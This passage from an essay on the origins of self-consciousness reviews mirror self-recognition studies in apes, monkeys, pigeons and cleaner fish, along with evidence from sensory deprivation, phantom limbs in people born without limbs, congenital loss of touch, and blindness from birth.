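Gallup also wanted to know whether chimpanzees need company to recognise themselves. He was testing an idea of the sociologist Charles Cooley and the philosopher George Herbert Mead, early supporters of the social view, that people form a concept of themselves by seeing themselves as others do. In 1971 Gallup and his colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees a mirror for nine days. One group came from the wild and lived together, while the other had been born in a laboratory and raised in isolation. The wild-born chimpanzees touched their marks 13.5 times as often as the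 isolated ones.

Suzanne Hill, Gallup and others tested three more chimpanzees reared in isolation, and none showed any sign of self-recognition. They then housed two of the three together for three months. When the researchers tested all three again, the two housed together showed signs of recognising themselves, while the one who had stayed alone did not. However, the comparison depends on that single animal.

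The isolated chimpanzees could move and touch themselves, so they experienced plenty of correlations between commands and sensations. If these were enough for mirror recognition, the animals should have recognised themselves. Epstein and Koerner offer two explanations for their failure that do not involve the self. Isolation may have made the chimpanzees too anxious to learn how a mirror works. Or they may not have realised that the animal in the mirror was behaving oddly, because they had never seen how other chimpanzees behave. Gallup rejected this second explanation because the isolated chimpanzees stayed interested in the mirror, but as Epstein and Koerner reply, an animal can be interested in an image without finding it odd.

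Woźniak's theory can also explain the result, because a chimpanzee that has never seen another lacks the model of others it needs to make sense of its reflection. So the experiment does not show whether the isolated chimpanzees needed to be looked at, as the social view implies, or to look at others, in order to recognize themselves.

In 2023 Jun Yokose, Takashi Kitamura and colleagues put white ink on the foreheads of black mice. The mice groomed their heads more in front of a mirror, but only if they were used to mirrors and had grown up with other black mice. Those reared alone or with white mice did not. The mice reared with white mice had company, so they seem to have lacked only the experience of seeing mice that looked like themselves. If mice are any guide to chimpanzees, this favours Woźniak's explanation over one based on attention from others. But the mice responded only to large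 spots of ink, which they could probably feel, so their grooming is weaker evidence of self-recognition than the behaviour of Gallup's chimpanzees, who could not feel the dye.

### Age, inheritance and a comparison with gorillas

Most chimpanzees are several years old before they show signs of recognising themselves. In 1993, Daniel Povinelli and colleagues gave mirrors to 92 chimpanzees of different ages, and 30 used the mirror to examine themselves at least once. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas* reports self-recognition in about 80 per cent of chimpanzees aged 8 to 16 and 35 per cent of older ones.

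The increase in youth could come from either maturation or experience. The decline is harder to explain as a loss of the ability, because older chimpanzees look at mirrors for as long as younger ones do. They may care less about a spot on their face. Ages for chimpanzees and children are also not strictly comparable, since, as Bard, Todd and colleagues note in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants*, animal psychologists have followed Gallup's methods and assumptions, while child psychologists have followed different ones.

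Rachel Morrison and Diana Reiss reported in 2018 that two young bottlenose dolphins examined themselves in a mirror at an earlier age than children usually do. Dolphins can swim from birth, so they control their movements better than a human baby does, which could give them earlier practice at matching movements to an image. But their brains also mature on a different schedule, which could explain the difference too. Reiss's group has since tested four beluga whales. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) report that a young female and her mother examined themselves at the mirror, and that the mother passed one mark test. The other two adults, given the same mirror, did neither.

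Several studies have linked chimpanzees' performance in front of a mirror to differences in their genes and brain anatomy. Recognition could still be learned, just as every child who can read had to learn, even though genes partly explain why some children learn more easily than others. A chimpanzee's genes might affect how soon it stops threatening its reflection, how curious it is, how fast it learns, or whether it can form a self-concept at all. A heritability estimate could not distinguish these possibilities.

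Gorillas are closely related to chimpanzees but hardly ever recognise themselves. One of the few exceptions was Koko, a gorilla reared by humans. Some researchers think that most gorillas fail because they avoid looking each other in the face, and that Koko never learned this habit. In the 2025 comparison, Lisa-Claire Vanhooland and colleagues gave hand-sized mirrors to 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas at a Dutch zoo. The gorillas readily held the mirrors up to their eyes, which counts against this explanation. Over two weeks, the apes touched or groomed themselves while looking at their reflection 27 times. Erika, a chimpanzee who was trying to drain an abscess on her nose, accounted for 22 of these, another chimpanzee for four, and a gorilla for one.

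Vanhooland and colleagues also tested whether the apes understood that their bodies could be in the way. They put food in a box on top of a pole. To reach it, an ape had to climb onto the box and then get off the lid before lifting it. Chimpanzees succeeded in 98 per cent of their attempts and gorillas in 97 per cent, and apes that used the mirror to look at themselves did no better than the rest. The study had only two clear cases of self-recognition and almost no failures at the box, so it could hardly have detected a relation between the tasks. Still, gorillas seem to take account of their own bodies without recognising them in a mirror. Perhaps they have a bodily self but not the self-concept that the mirror test requires. Alternatively, they may have solved the box task by feeling the lid push against them or by watching each other.

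### Teaching monkeys to find a spot on the face

Liangtang Chang, Neng Gong and colleagues in Shanghai tried to teach rhesus monkeys to recognize themselves in mirrors, which mirror exposure alone had not done. *Mirror-Induced Self-Directed Behaviors in Rhesus Monkeys after Visual-Somatosensory Training* (2015) describes the training. A monkey sat facing a mirror in a chair that held its head still. The researchers shone a red laser spot on its face, strong enough to cause mild irritation, and gave it food when it touched the spot. Each time, the monkey felt something on its face and saw a spot and a hand on the face in the mirror.

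*Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (Liu, Liu and Huang, 2017), a commentary on the research, reports that the monkeys touched up to 95 per cent of the spots after 12 to 38 days of training. The monkeys kept doing so when the researchers switched to a light the animals could not feel and stopped giving food. They also touched odourless dye and a virtual mark on their faces in a live video. Back in their home cages, five of the seven trained monkeys touched marks and then looked at or smelled their fingers, and used the mirror to explore body parts they could not normally see. Four untrained monkeys who were used to mirrors did none of this. Gong told Live Science, in *Can Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in the Mirror?*, that the ability lasted at least a year and that untrained monkeys did not pick it up from trained ones.

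Gallup called the study "fundamentally flawed". He said it showed only that monkeys could learn to do something, not that they understood it, and joked that he could train a pigeon to choose the right answers in a university entrance exam. The monkeys might have learned a rule such as "when the face in the mirror has a mark, touch your own face". To test this, the researchers put trained monkeys in a cage with an untrained monkey that had a mark on its face. According to Discover's *Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in a Mirror*, the trained monkeys rubbed and licked the other monkey's mark and did not paw at their own faces. So they had not learned to touch their own faces whenever they saw a marked monkey, but they might still have learned to do so whenever they saw a mark in a mirror.

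In their next experiment, Chang and colleagues used training that did not involve the face. *Monkeys Spontaneously Show Mirror Self-Recognition after Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (2017), from the Institute of Neuroscience, Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes the method. Three monkeys again sat in front of a mirror with their heads fixed. The researchers shone a harmless spot of light on a board beside each monkey, where it could see the spot only in the mirror, and gave it food if it touched the exact place. To do so, the monkey had to match a position in the mirror with the felt position of its arm. After two to four weeks, the monkeys were almost always right.

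Then the researchers moved the light to the monkey's face. All three monkeys touched the lit spot, although nobody had trained them to touch themselves. They also passed the standard mark test with dye, both in the chair and in their home cages, and used the mirror to look at hidden parts of their bodies. Liu and colleagues describe a further test in which a trained and an untrained monkey were on either side of a partition that was either glass or a mirror. The monkeys treated each other as companions through the glass, but only the trained one touched itself when the partition was a mirror.

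This is much better evidence than the first experiment, but the monkeys could have passed the mark test without realising that the face in the mirror was their own. They had learned to reach for the real location of a spot they saw in the mirror. That location had sometimes been on the board, and now it was on a face a short distance away, so they could reach for it in the same way. This explanation works less well for what the monkeys did in their cages, because nobody had rewarded them for looking at their own genitals. They moved their bodies to get a better view, as if they knew that moving would change what they saw of themselves.

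Some monkeys may need less teaching. In *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010) observed that rhesus monkeys with head implants for brain recordings examined themselves in front of a mirror without the laser training, though they failed the mark test. The implants were large enough to touch and see, so they may have taught the monkeys what Chang's monkeys learned from the laser, without deliberate training.

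### What changes in the brain?

In *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* (2021), Bretas, Taoka and colleagues trained one Japanese macaque without rewarding her for touching herself. For two weeks, an experimenter gently touched her and moved her limbs while she sat in front of a full-length mirror. By the end, she reached for a laser spot on her body that she could see only in the mirror, and groomed hidden parts of her body without prompting.

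The researchers then recorded 822 neurons in and around a part of the cortex that processes touch over large areas of the body. Of these, 124 responded to something the monkey saw, and 36 of the 124 responded to things she saw in the mirror. For example, a neuron might respond to a hand approaching a part of her back that she could see only in the mirror. Seven neurons responded when her hand touched her own body, and five others responded when it touched the experimenter or an object but not herself.

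These responses show that information from the mirror reached a part of the brain concerned with the monkey's own body. Bretas and colleagues made no recordings before training, so they cannot show that training caused this. They also tested only one monkey and judged most of the responses by watching and listening as they happened. They accept that the activity does not prove that she consciously recognised herself.

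During training, the experimenter moved the monkey's limbs for her, so her own commands did not link her body with its reflection. She could have learned from the match between what she saw and what she felt, the correlation that de Klerk and colleagues emphasise. Woźniak gives the main role to commands but can accept this possibility, because an adult monkey has already spent years moving its own body.

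### Pigeons that pass with less than 15 hours of mirrors

Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to pass the mirror test long before anyone had trained a monkey to do so. Skinner was the leading behaviourist in American psychology, and according to Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness*, he intended such experiments to mock psychologists who explained behaviour by inner mental processes.

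In 1981, researchers taught three pigeons two skills over ten days. First, without a mirror, they stuck blue dots on parts of the pigeons' bodies that the birds could see and gave them food for pecking the dots. Then they taught the pigeons to use a mirror. They flashed a blue dot on the wall behind a pigeon while it faced the mirror, and fed it if it turned round and pecked where the dot had been. The pigeons spent less than 15 hours with the mirror and never practised using it to find a dot on their own bodies.

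The researchers stuck a dot on the pigeon's breast and put a white bib round its neck. An upright pigeon could see the dot in the mirror, but if it lowered its head to look, the bib covered the dot. None of the three birds pecked at the dot in three minutes without the mirror, but in three minutes with it they made 29 pecks towards the part of the bib over the dot. This was more than ten times the rate at which Gallup's chimpanzees touched their marks. Carl Cheney later got the same result with four more pigeons. Another group did not, but it had trouble teaching its two birds the preliminary skills.

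Epstein and Koerner think children and chimpanzees pass by combining the same two skills, touching spots on their bodies and finding things with a mirror, and that they learn these skills without a teacher. They say it would count against their explanation if a child or chimpanzee passed without one of the skills. They admit that the experiment shows only that such an explanation is plausible, since a pigeon and a child may pass in different ways. The trousers experiment suggests that children do something more, because the two skills should have been enough whatever trousers the children were wearing.

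The trained monkeys also did something that nobody reported in the pigeons.

| | What the training linked | Duration | Passed | Examined itself unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaques, 2015 | Spot on the face in the mirror and a feeling on the face | 2–5 weeks | 7 of 7 in the chair | 5 of 7 |
| Macaques, 2017 | Spot on a board in the mirror and the felt position of the arm | 2–4 weeks | 3 of 3 | yes |
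| Macaque, 2021 | Sight of the body in the mirror and the feeling of touch and movement | 2 weeks | 1 of 1 | yes |
| Pigeons, 1981 | Dots on the body and pecking; dots in the mirror and their real places | 10 days | 3 of 3 | not reported |

Pigeons do not usually use mirrors to groom themselves, even after training. So passing the mark test is not enough to show that an animal has a self-concept, and the monkeys' unprompted behaviour matters more than their success on the test.

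### Fish that scrape their throats

The cleaner wrasse is a reef fish a few centimetres long that eats parasites off other fish. Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported in 2019 that it passes the mark test. They injected a small brown mark under the skin of the throat, which the fish could see only in a mirror. After looking at its reflection, the fish scraped its throat against the bottom or a rock. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) reports that 37 of 38 fish with brown marks passed. None of the ten fish with blue or green marks scraped their throats. Kohda and colleagues suggest that only the brown marks looked like parasites, and that many other species fail because the marks mean nothing to them.

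Gallup and James Anderson argued in 2020 that there was no conclusive evidence of self-recognition in any animal except chimpanzees and, to some degree, orangutans. One objection to the fish experiments is that an injected mark might itch, although blue and green marks should itch as much as brown ones. Another objection is that a cleaner wrasse might take its reflection for another fish with a parasite and scrape itself in response.

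Photographs help to answer both objections. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* reports that cleaner wrasse that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of both themselves and strangers. After experience with a mirror, they attacked the strangers much more than themselves. They also attacked pictures of their own body with a stranger's face, but not pictures of a stranger's body with their own face. Unmarked fish were then shown photographs with a brown mark on the throat. They scraped their own throats only if the photograph was of themselves and they had already used a mirror. These fish had nothing under their skin to itch, and seeing a parasite-like mark on another fish did not make them scrape.

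A photograph doesn't move, so the fish must have remembered what their faces looked like, which they must have learned from the mirror. Kohda and colleagues conclude that the fish have a mental image of themselves, which the researchers regard as a form of private self-awareness. A more cautious conclusion is that the fish linked a particular face with their own bodies, similar to what Tannenbaum's creature does with its name. This link could lead a fish to scrape its throat without the fish thinking about itself.

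Kohda's group now argues that cleaner wrasse do not acquire self-awareness by learning. In earlier experiments, the fish had days to get used to the mirror before the researchers marked them. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror. Seven attacked their reflection at first. All nine then went through a stage of approaching the mirror, tilting or lining up their bodies with the image, and watching it as they swam away. Six scraped their throats within two hours, the fastest about half an hour after the mirror appeared. Days later, three fish carried pieces of shrimp up the tank, dropped them beside the mirror, and followed the reflections as the shrimp sank.

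Sogawa and colleagues reason that the fish must already have been self-aware, because associative learning could not produce self-recognition so fast. But the fish's speed does not rule out learning, because associative learning can be quick when one event reliably follows another. With the learning rate of 0.3 from the earlier example of Rescorla and Wagner's rule, ten pairings would raise a link from zero to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97 out of a possible 1. The fish typically made about ten of their distinctive testing movements, over some 14 minutes, and the reflection matched them every time.

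A fish has never seen its own throat, though, so it must somehow match the throat in the mirror to the one it can feel. Chang's monkeys needed weeks to learn something similar. Cleaner wrasse may learn it faster because they spend their lives finding small brown spots on other fish, or they may have an inborn map of a fish's body. Such a map would support the innate-body view for fish, but it would be a bodily self, which a fish could have without a self-concept.

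### Created, revealed or bypassed

Training an animal to pass the mirror test could have done any of three things, because "self-recognition" covers both knowing that a reflection is one's own and having a self to recognise. The training may have created a self-concept. It may have revealed one that the animal already had, by teaching it how mirrors work. Or it may have taught a skill that does not need a self-concept, in which case the animal could pass without being self-conscious.

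Chang's group thinks training reveals a self that was already there. Gong compared the monkey brain to hardware that needs extra software, and the 2017 paper suggests that untrained monkeys fail because they cannot match the mirror image with the felt position of their bodies, not because they lack bodily self-consciousness. If that is right, the experiments show how monkeys learned about mirrors but not how they became aware of their bodies.

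To find out whether mirror training creates a sense of self or reveals an existing one, researchers could give monkeys tests that don't involve mirrors before and after the training. They could use the box on a pole to test the bodily self, and something like the toddler experiment with the child's toys and Sven's to test the self-concept. If monkeys got better at remembering which objects were theirs after learning to use a mirror, and untrained monkeys did not, the training would have changed more than their use of mirrors. If both groups did equally well from the start, the trained monkeys would have had some sense of self before the training.

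A version of the trousers experiment could show whether trained monkeys pass the mark test without recognising themselves. Researchers could dye a trained monkey's legs another colour while it slept, cover them from its direct view and put a mark on one of them. If the monkey had only learned to locate spots with a mirror, it should reach for the mark as easily as before, but if it compared the reflection with an idea of how it looked, it should hesitate, as the two-year-olds did, until it had seen its new legs directly. Researchers could also use still photographs, a test that the fish have passed and that no animal could pass just by matching movements.

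Researchers also need better control groups. Chang's untrained monkeys had seen mirrors but had not spent weeks reaching for lights and earning food, so they differed from the trained monkeys in more than their experience of the correlation between movement and image. Another group could do the same reaching with a screen in place of the mirror, showing each monkey's image a few seconds late. These monkeys would get as much practice, food and attention, but their movements would not match the image. If they still examined themselves in front of a real mirror afterwards, the correlation cannot have been the cause.

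Giving monkeys of different ages the same training would help to separate learning from maturation. Liu and colleagues ask how early in life a monkey can acquire mirror recognition. If infants and adults both learned it in a few weeks, experience would be the main thing that untrained monkeys lack. If infants failed until a certain age however much they practised, and then learned quickly, the training's success would depend on something that matures by itself, as it may in the toddlers who practised touching their faces.

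## Growing up without the usual bodily sensations

Deprivation tests the learned-correlation view more sharply than training an animal with new correlations does, because it removes correlations that nearly every animal experiences. An ordinary baby has both an evolved nervous system and months of practice at moving and feeling, so its sense of its body could come from either. Someone who has never felt their hands has not had that practice with them, so if they still have an ordinary bodily self, it cannot have come from feeling in their hands.

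Studying people who grow up without some bodily sensations can never fully test whether self-consciousness is learned from bodily experience, because no living person lacks every sensation. Signals from the heartbeat, breathing and hunger remain. The only person who feels nothing at all is the imaginary flying man in Avicenna's thought experiment. If a real person with few sensations is self-conscious, someone who thinks self-consciousness is learned can reply that the person learned it from the sensations that remained.

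### Kittens, monkeys and a chimpanzee

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on kittens that had mostly lived in the dark until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. The kittens then spent three hours a day in the light, two at a time, inside a striped drum. One walked in a harness, and bars transmitted its movements to a small gondola carrying the other. Both saw much the same stripes going past, but only the walking kitten caused this motion with its own steps.

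The walking kittens soon stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and they avoided the deep side of a drop covered with glass. The carried kittens did not stretch out their paws, and they stepped onto the deep side as readily as the shallow one, although their eyes could follow a moving object. After two days of running free in a lit room, they did as well as the walking kittens.

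The result seems to favour Woźniak's version of the learned-correlation view. But the passengers may have stopped paying attention to stripes they could not control. Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens that could not walk around but had toy cars to watch also learned to avoid the deep side.

Held and Joseph Bauer raised monkeys from birth in an apparatus that hid their bodies from them. At 35 days, the researchers let each monkey see one hand. The monkey stared at the hand for long periods, much as a human baby does, and was bad at reaching for things. Its reaching with that hand improved over about ten hours of watching it, but its reaching with the hidden hand improved very little. The monkeys could evidently feel both hands all along, but had to learn separately where each one would appear.

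Henry Nissen, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes (1951) restricted touch instead of sight. From the age of about four weeks until he was two and a half, a chimpanzee called Rob wore cardboard cylinders over his forearms, hands, lower legs and feet. He could see normally and learned to tell objects apart by sight at the usual rate, but he was poor at locating touches on his body and did not groom or cling as young chimpanzees do. The researchers also tried to teach him to turn his head towards whichever hand they touched, which he had not mastered after 2,000 trials, while another chimpanzee learned it in about 200. Rob therefore recovered much less than the kittens, though he was only one animal and his upbringing was strange in other ways.

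Movement can survive a more drastic loss of sensation. In *Diminution of early environmental control through perinatal and prenatal somatosensory deafferentation* (1975), researchers surgically removed all feeling from the forelimbs of six monkeys on the day they were born. Without special training, all six came to use these limbs to support their weight, walk and clasp objects, including two that the researchers had also blinded. The four that could see also climbed and reached for things. None picked things up between thumb and forefinger until the researchers trained them to.

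All these experiments concern the links between a body and the space around it. A kitten that steps over a drop has misjudged a depth, but it may still have known that the paws were its own. The passenger kittens also spent most of each day moving about in the dark, where they could feel their own legs normally. Rob's case comes closer to the bodily self, because he could not locate touches on his own skin, but the mirror test for chimpanzees did not exist for almost another twenty years. Unlike Rob, the chimpanzees that later failed the test had grown up with free use of their limbs but without company.

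### Phantoms of limbs that never formed

Most people who lose an arm still feel that it is there. If such phantoms are only memories of the lost limb, people born without the limb should never have them. Hilti and Brugger (2009), in *Incarnation and animation*, trace the question to the physiologist Gabriel Valentin, who described four such people with phantoms in 1836. One was a 19-year-old woman born without a left hand who felt a palm and five fingers. When Valentin pressed particular nerves in people's stumps, they felt tingling in the phantom fingers that those nerves would normally have supplied. They were unlikely to have known enough anatomy to invent this. His work received little attention, and in 1915 the neurologist Arnold Pick stated in passing, without evidence, that people born without a limb have no phantoms. Textbooks treated this as fact for decades.

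In the largest survey that Hilti and Brugger list, by Ronald Melzack and colleagues in 1997, 15 of 76 people born without all or part of a limb reported a phantom limb. The two reviewers put the average across all studies at 16.1 per cent. That is slightly too high, because they counted seven single cases among the people with phantoms but not among the people examined. Without those cases, the figure is 53 out of 372, or 14 per cent. Excluding two more reports that describe only people with phantoms, and correcting the size of one survey from 17 to 27 participants, lowers it to 47 out of 376, or one in eight.

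Melzack took the phantoms as evidence of an inborn map. In *Phantom limbs and the concept of a neuromatrix* (1990), he proposed that the brain network that underlies the feeling of having a body has a genetically determined basis, which experience modifies. The Psychologist describes a case that seems to fit, a woman known as R.N. who was born with three fingers and a rudimentary thumb on her right hand and lost the hand at 18 after a car crash. Her phantom hand had five fingers, some of them too short. It is as if the plan for a complete hand had been there all along and her real hand had kept her from feeling it. Hilti and Brugger mention four people with phantoms from birth, three of whom first noticed them after a slight injury to the stump.

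If everyone is born with such a map, though, it is odd that seven in eight people don't feel the missing limb. Phantoms are also more common the longer people had the limb before losing it, as Wilkins, McGrath and colleagues (1998) found among 60 Canadians aged 8 to 18 in *Phantom limb sensations and phantom limb pain in child and adolescent amputees*.

| | Reported a phantom |
|---|---|
| Born without the limb | 2 of 27 (7%) |
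| Lost it by the age of six | 9 of 19 (47%) |
| Lost it after the age of six | 14 of 14 (100%) |

This fits the idea that people feel only limbs they have learned to feel. But phantoms tend to fade, and the children who lost a limb early had about seven years to get used to the loss, compared with fewer than three for the others. Only about a quarter of the families the researchers wrote to took part. Five parents declined because their child was born without a limb and had no phantom, so the true share of that group with phantoms may be even lower than 7 per cent.

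Brain studies support this, at least for people without phantoms. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* compared amputees with people born with one hand who felt no phantom. In the part of the cortex that deals with touch, amputees still had distinct patterns of activity for the fingers of the missing hand, while those born without the hand had a much weaker representation of it. A magnetic pulse to the motor cortex can make an amputee's phantom hand seem to twitch. According to *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand*, the pulse produced no such sensation in people born without the hand who felt no phantom. Their motor cortex may have no map of the hand, or the map may be too strongly suppressed for the pulse to activate it.

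### Could people learn a limb by watching others?

A person born without arms has seen thousands of other people's arms, and any sense of having arms could come from that. In *Mapping the Invisible Hand*, Longo, Long and Haggard (2012) consider this possibility alongside an innate origin and connect it with George Herbert Mead's version of the social view. Hilti and Brugger quote a woman without arms or legs who wrote of her sister Deb, "I saw her body move", and said she felt the movements too.

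Peter Brugger and colleagues studied another woman, AZ, in 2000. She was born without forearms or legs but has felt a complete body, apart from some toes, for as long as she can remember. When they asked her to fold her phantom arms, she put the left one on top. She said that folding them the other way felt extremely awkward, as it does for most people. When she imitated drawings of hands, the feeling was least vivid for a posture that real fingers cannot adopt. These details would be hard to fake. It is also a little hard to see how she could have learned the awkwardness by watching, since folded arms look much the same either way.

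Funk, Brugger and Shiffrar (2005) compared AZ with CL, a journalist born without arms who has never had phantom limbs. The researchers showed them two alternating pictures of a hand, so that the hand appeared to move. The shortest path between the two positions was impossible for a real hand. AZ, like people with hands, saw the impossible movement when the pictures alternated quickly and a longer, possible one when they alternated slowly. CL saw the impossible movement at every speed.

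CL, a journalist in his forties, has no phantom arms, though he should have them if either watching other people or an inborn map were enough to create them. Perhaps people differ in how readily they match other bodies to their own, or in whether the brain uses the unused part of the map for other purposes, but two people are too few to show which.

Hilti and Brugger point out that even a newborn's phantom arm need not be genetic, since the baby could have learned about its body in the womb. This could explain a phantom hand in a child who lost the hand late in gestation. It is much less plausible for a limb that never formed, because the limb's development fails before the eighth week and researchers first see fetuses bringing hand to mouth at about the twelfth. Such a fetus could have learned about an arm only from its other arm, if it had one, and AZ had neither forearm.

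A few people have the reverse condition, in which they feel that a healthy leg does not belong to them and want a surgeon to remove it, even though they can move it at will and it hurts when pinched. Hilti and Brugger cite interviews with 52 such people, most of whom first had the wish in childhood or early adolescence. Many can point to the exact line on the leg where the unwanted part begins. Such a leg meets every condition that the learned-correlation view sets for ownership, including double touch, so correlation does not seem to be enough to make a limb feel like one's own. Brain scans of three people with the condition suggest why. Touching the accepted foot produced activity in an area of the right parietal lobe that combines the senses, but touching the unwanted foot did not. If that is typical, the leg's signals reach the brain but never become part of its picture of the body. This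 explanation fits some cases badly. One man had his right leg amputated, then wanted to lose several fingers, and finally cut his left forearm with an axe, which looks more like a general wish to be disabled.

### A woman who has never felt her body

*Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* describes Kim, who was born without working nerves from her skin. She has never felt anything on her body, her face or even the surface of her eyes. Inside her mouth, she can tell whether a touch is above or below but not which side it is on, and she gags if something touches the back of her palate. The paper's main finding is that she still developed normally, both cognitively and socioemotionally.

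Kim also lacks the nerve fibres that respond to slow stroking, so her parents' caresses cannot have given her the pleasant feeling that other babies get from them. This is a problem for Fotopoulou and Tsakiris if they think stroking is essential to the bodily self, although Kim was still fed, rocked and talked to.

She is very probably KS, a woman tested by Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021) in *Perception of body shape and size without touch or proprioception*. KS has no sensory nerve fibres from any part of her body, so she has never had proprioception either. When they tested her, she was 40, used a wheelchair and had a law degree. The researchers compared her with IW, a 66-year-old man who had lost touch and proprioception from the neck down at 19, and with people of similar ages who had normal sensation.

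IW and KS each had to pick the true picture of their own hand from 15 versions, most of which the researchers had squashed in one direction or the other. On a scale where 1.00 is the correct ratio of length to width, the comparison group averaged 0.95, so people normally think their hands are a little wider than they are. For the hand they preferred to use, IW chose 0.91 and KS 0.98, neither clearly different from the comparison group. For the other hand, IW chose 1.02 and KS 1.12, so KS imagined hers as distinctly too slender. She also did worse than IW or the comparison group at saying where the knuckles and fingertips of a hidden hand were, and before that task she had to learn the names of her fingers, most of which she rarely uses.

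Another task measured an involuntary response. How fast people notice a spot of light normally depends on how near it is to their hands, even if they can't see their hands. This was true of KS as long as she could see her hands, but it was not true of IW. Miall and colleagues suggest that KS has partly replaced proprioception with sight, while IW, who grew up relying on proprioception, lost his unconscious sense of the body when he lost proprioception.

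The two people compared differ in age, sex and much else. But if the suggestion is right, it is among the better evidence for learning in this field, because KS's brain came to treat the space around her hands as special using only vision. An inborn map could have helped, but it cannot have contained the exact shape of her hand, or she would have been better at recognising that shape.

KS can discuss her abilities and remarks on her trouble judging distances. Accounts of her give no reason to doubt that she is self-aware. But she was tested as an adult, so the tests can't show whether she became self-aware later than usual. The University of Cambridge's *The incredible, adaptable brain* makes the same criticism of research on the brain's body maps, nearly all of which comes from adults and so can't show when a change took place or what caused it.

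Some people have a milder version of the condition because of mutations in *PIEZO2*, a gene for a protein that turns pressure and stretch into nerve signals. *Piezo2 in Mechanosensory Biology* ranks the loss of proprioception among the most serious effects. In 2016 Alexander Chesler, Carsten Bönnemann and colleagues described two such patients, aged 9 and 19. They could walk, but when they couldn't see, they staggered or fell and could not tell which way someone was moving their joints. They still felt heat and pain. Both could report what they did and didn't feel, which takes a self-concept, but the researchers were studying the senses and did not ask when their self-concept had developed.

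### Losing touch and proprioception as an adult

IW's case shows how much people ordinarily rely on proprioception. When he cannot see his body, he cannot directly tell how his trunk and limbs are arranged, according to *The importance of visual control and biomechanics*. At first he could not move in any controlled way. He taught himself to sit, stand and gesture by watching and planning each movement, which takes all his attention. He cannot move if he cannot think, according to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, so he goes to bed when he has a bad cold.

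Yet he knows that the body he is moving is his own. People with this kind of nerve damage can usually still feel heat and pain. *The where of bodily awareness* reports that when something hot touches a hand they cannot see, they can say where it touched them but cannot point to the place with their other hand. They can also show the place on a drawing if they can see the hand they are pointing with. They still have a conscious map of their body but have lost the means of guiding a hand to a place on it.

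*Proprioception as a sensory root for body and motor awareness* suggests that proprioception matters more than this. Among 46 people with strokes on the right side of the brain, those with worse proprioception were more likely to feel that their paralysed left arm was not theirs, or to deny that it was paralysed. But the strokes had damaged the right parietal lobe and its connections, whereas IW's illness damaged his nerves. A person may be able to do without the signals but still need the part of the brain that combines them. In any case, like Anscombe's adult in the sensory deprivation tank, IW had already had time to form a sense of himself, since he fell ill at 19. KS is therefore better evidence on whether self-consciousness can begin without these sensations.

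### Blind from birth

A person blind from birth cannot match how a kick looks to how it feels, has never made eye contact with a caregiver, and cannot pass the mirror test. Woźniak expected such a person to lack a visual model of the body but to have the other models, and the evidence largely supports this.

Valeria Petkova, Henrik Ehrsson and a colleague (2012) used a version of the rubber hand illusion that needs no sight. The experimenter uses a blindfolded person's left forefinger to stroke a rubber hand, and strokes the person's real right hand at the same moment. Most sighted people soon feel that they are touching their own hand. Ten people with severe visual impairment or blindness from birth did not feel this, although they were as good as the sighted group at locating their real hands. They seem to combine touches on the two hands less readily, perhaps because sight normally teaches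 people to place both hands in a common space.

A 2004 experiment by Brigitte Röder and colleagues supports that explanation. When their hands are crossed, people who went blind later in life get confused about which hand was touched first, as sighted adults do, but people blind from birth don't. So early sight has a lasting effect on how people locate touch, and people who never had it develop a somewhat different bodily self. Dominika Radziun, Ehrsson and colleagues found in 2023 that blind people were also more accurate than sighted people at counting their own heartbeats, as one might expect if they rely more on the signals they have.

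Blind children may take longer to develop a self-concept. Selma Fraiberg and Edna Adelson reported in 1973 that the blind children they followed were late to use "I" correctly and to let a doll stand for themselves in play, though they eventually did both. Miguel Pérez-Pereira later found that some blind children have no trouble with "I" and "you". Southgate could attribute any delay to the lack of eye contact, and Woźniak could attribute it to not seeing other people's bodies. It could equally be a delay in language, since "you" is hard to learn if you can't see whom someone is addressing.

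Blind people care how they appear to others. Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto examined photographs of judo fighters at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Fighters blind from birth, who had never seen anyone react to winning or losing, threw back their heads and spread their arms when they won and slumped their shoulders when they lost, much like sighted fighters.

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and was almost seven when Anne Sullivan began to teach her words by spelling them into her hand. "Before my teacher came to me, I did not know that I am," she wrote in 1908. Yet she could already run about, feel her own face and bump into the furniture, so she had all the correlations between command and touch that Condillac gave his statue. Her account fits the social view. But she was recalling early childhood as an adult, and by her own description she had already been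 using signs for things she wanted and had noticed that other people talked with their mouths.

### Spare signals

No single sense is necessary for self-consciousness. KS has no touch or proprioception and people blind from birth have no sight, yet all of them are plainly self-conscious. We would expect this if babies are born with a core sense of the body, because the core would be there whichever sense was missing. We would also expect it if babies learn about their bodies from any signal that goes along with their commands to move. KS could watch her arm rise when she tried to lift it, and a blind baby can feel its arm rise and hear itself bang on the cot.

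The two explanations differ over what happens when several senses are missing together. If self-consciousness is learned, children should take longer to develop it the fewer sensory signals they receive. If it has an inborn core, that core should be in place on time and only its practical use should suffer. To check this, researchers would have to follow children with different combinations of sensory losses from birth and test them without mirrors, using something like the toy-memory task or the blanket on the shopping cart. These children are so rare that hospitals in many countries would have to take part to find enough of them.

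A single case could seriously weaken the learned-correlation view. Suppose a child born blind and without arms described having two arms, with elbows, wrists and five fingers on each hand, as soon as she could talk. She could not have learned this from her own body or by watching other people. She might have felt the hands that carried and dressed her, so her description would have to come early and include more detail than she could have learned from their touch.

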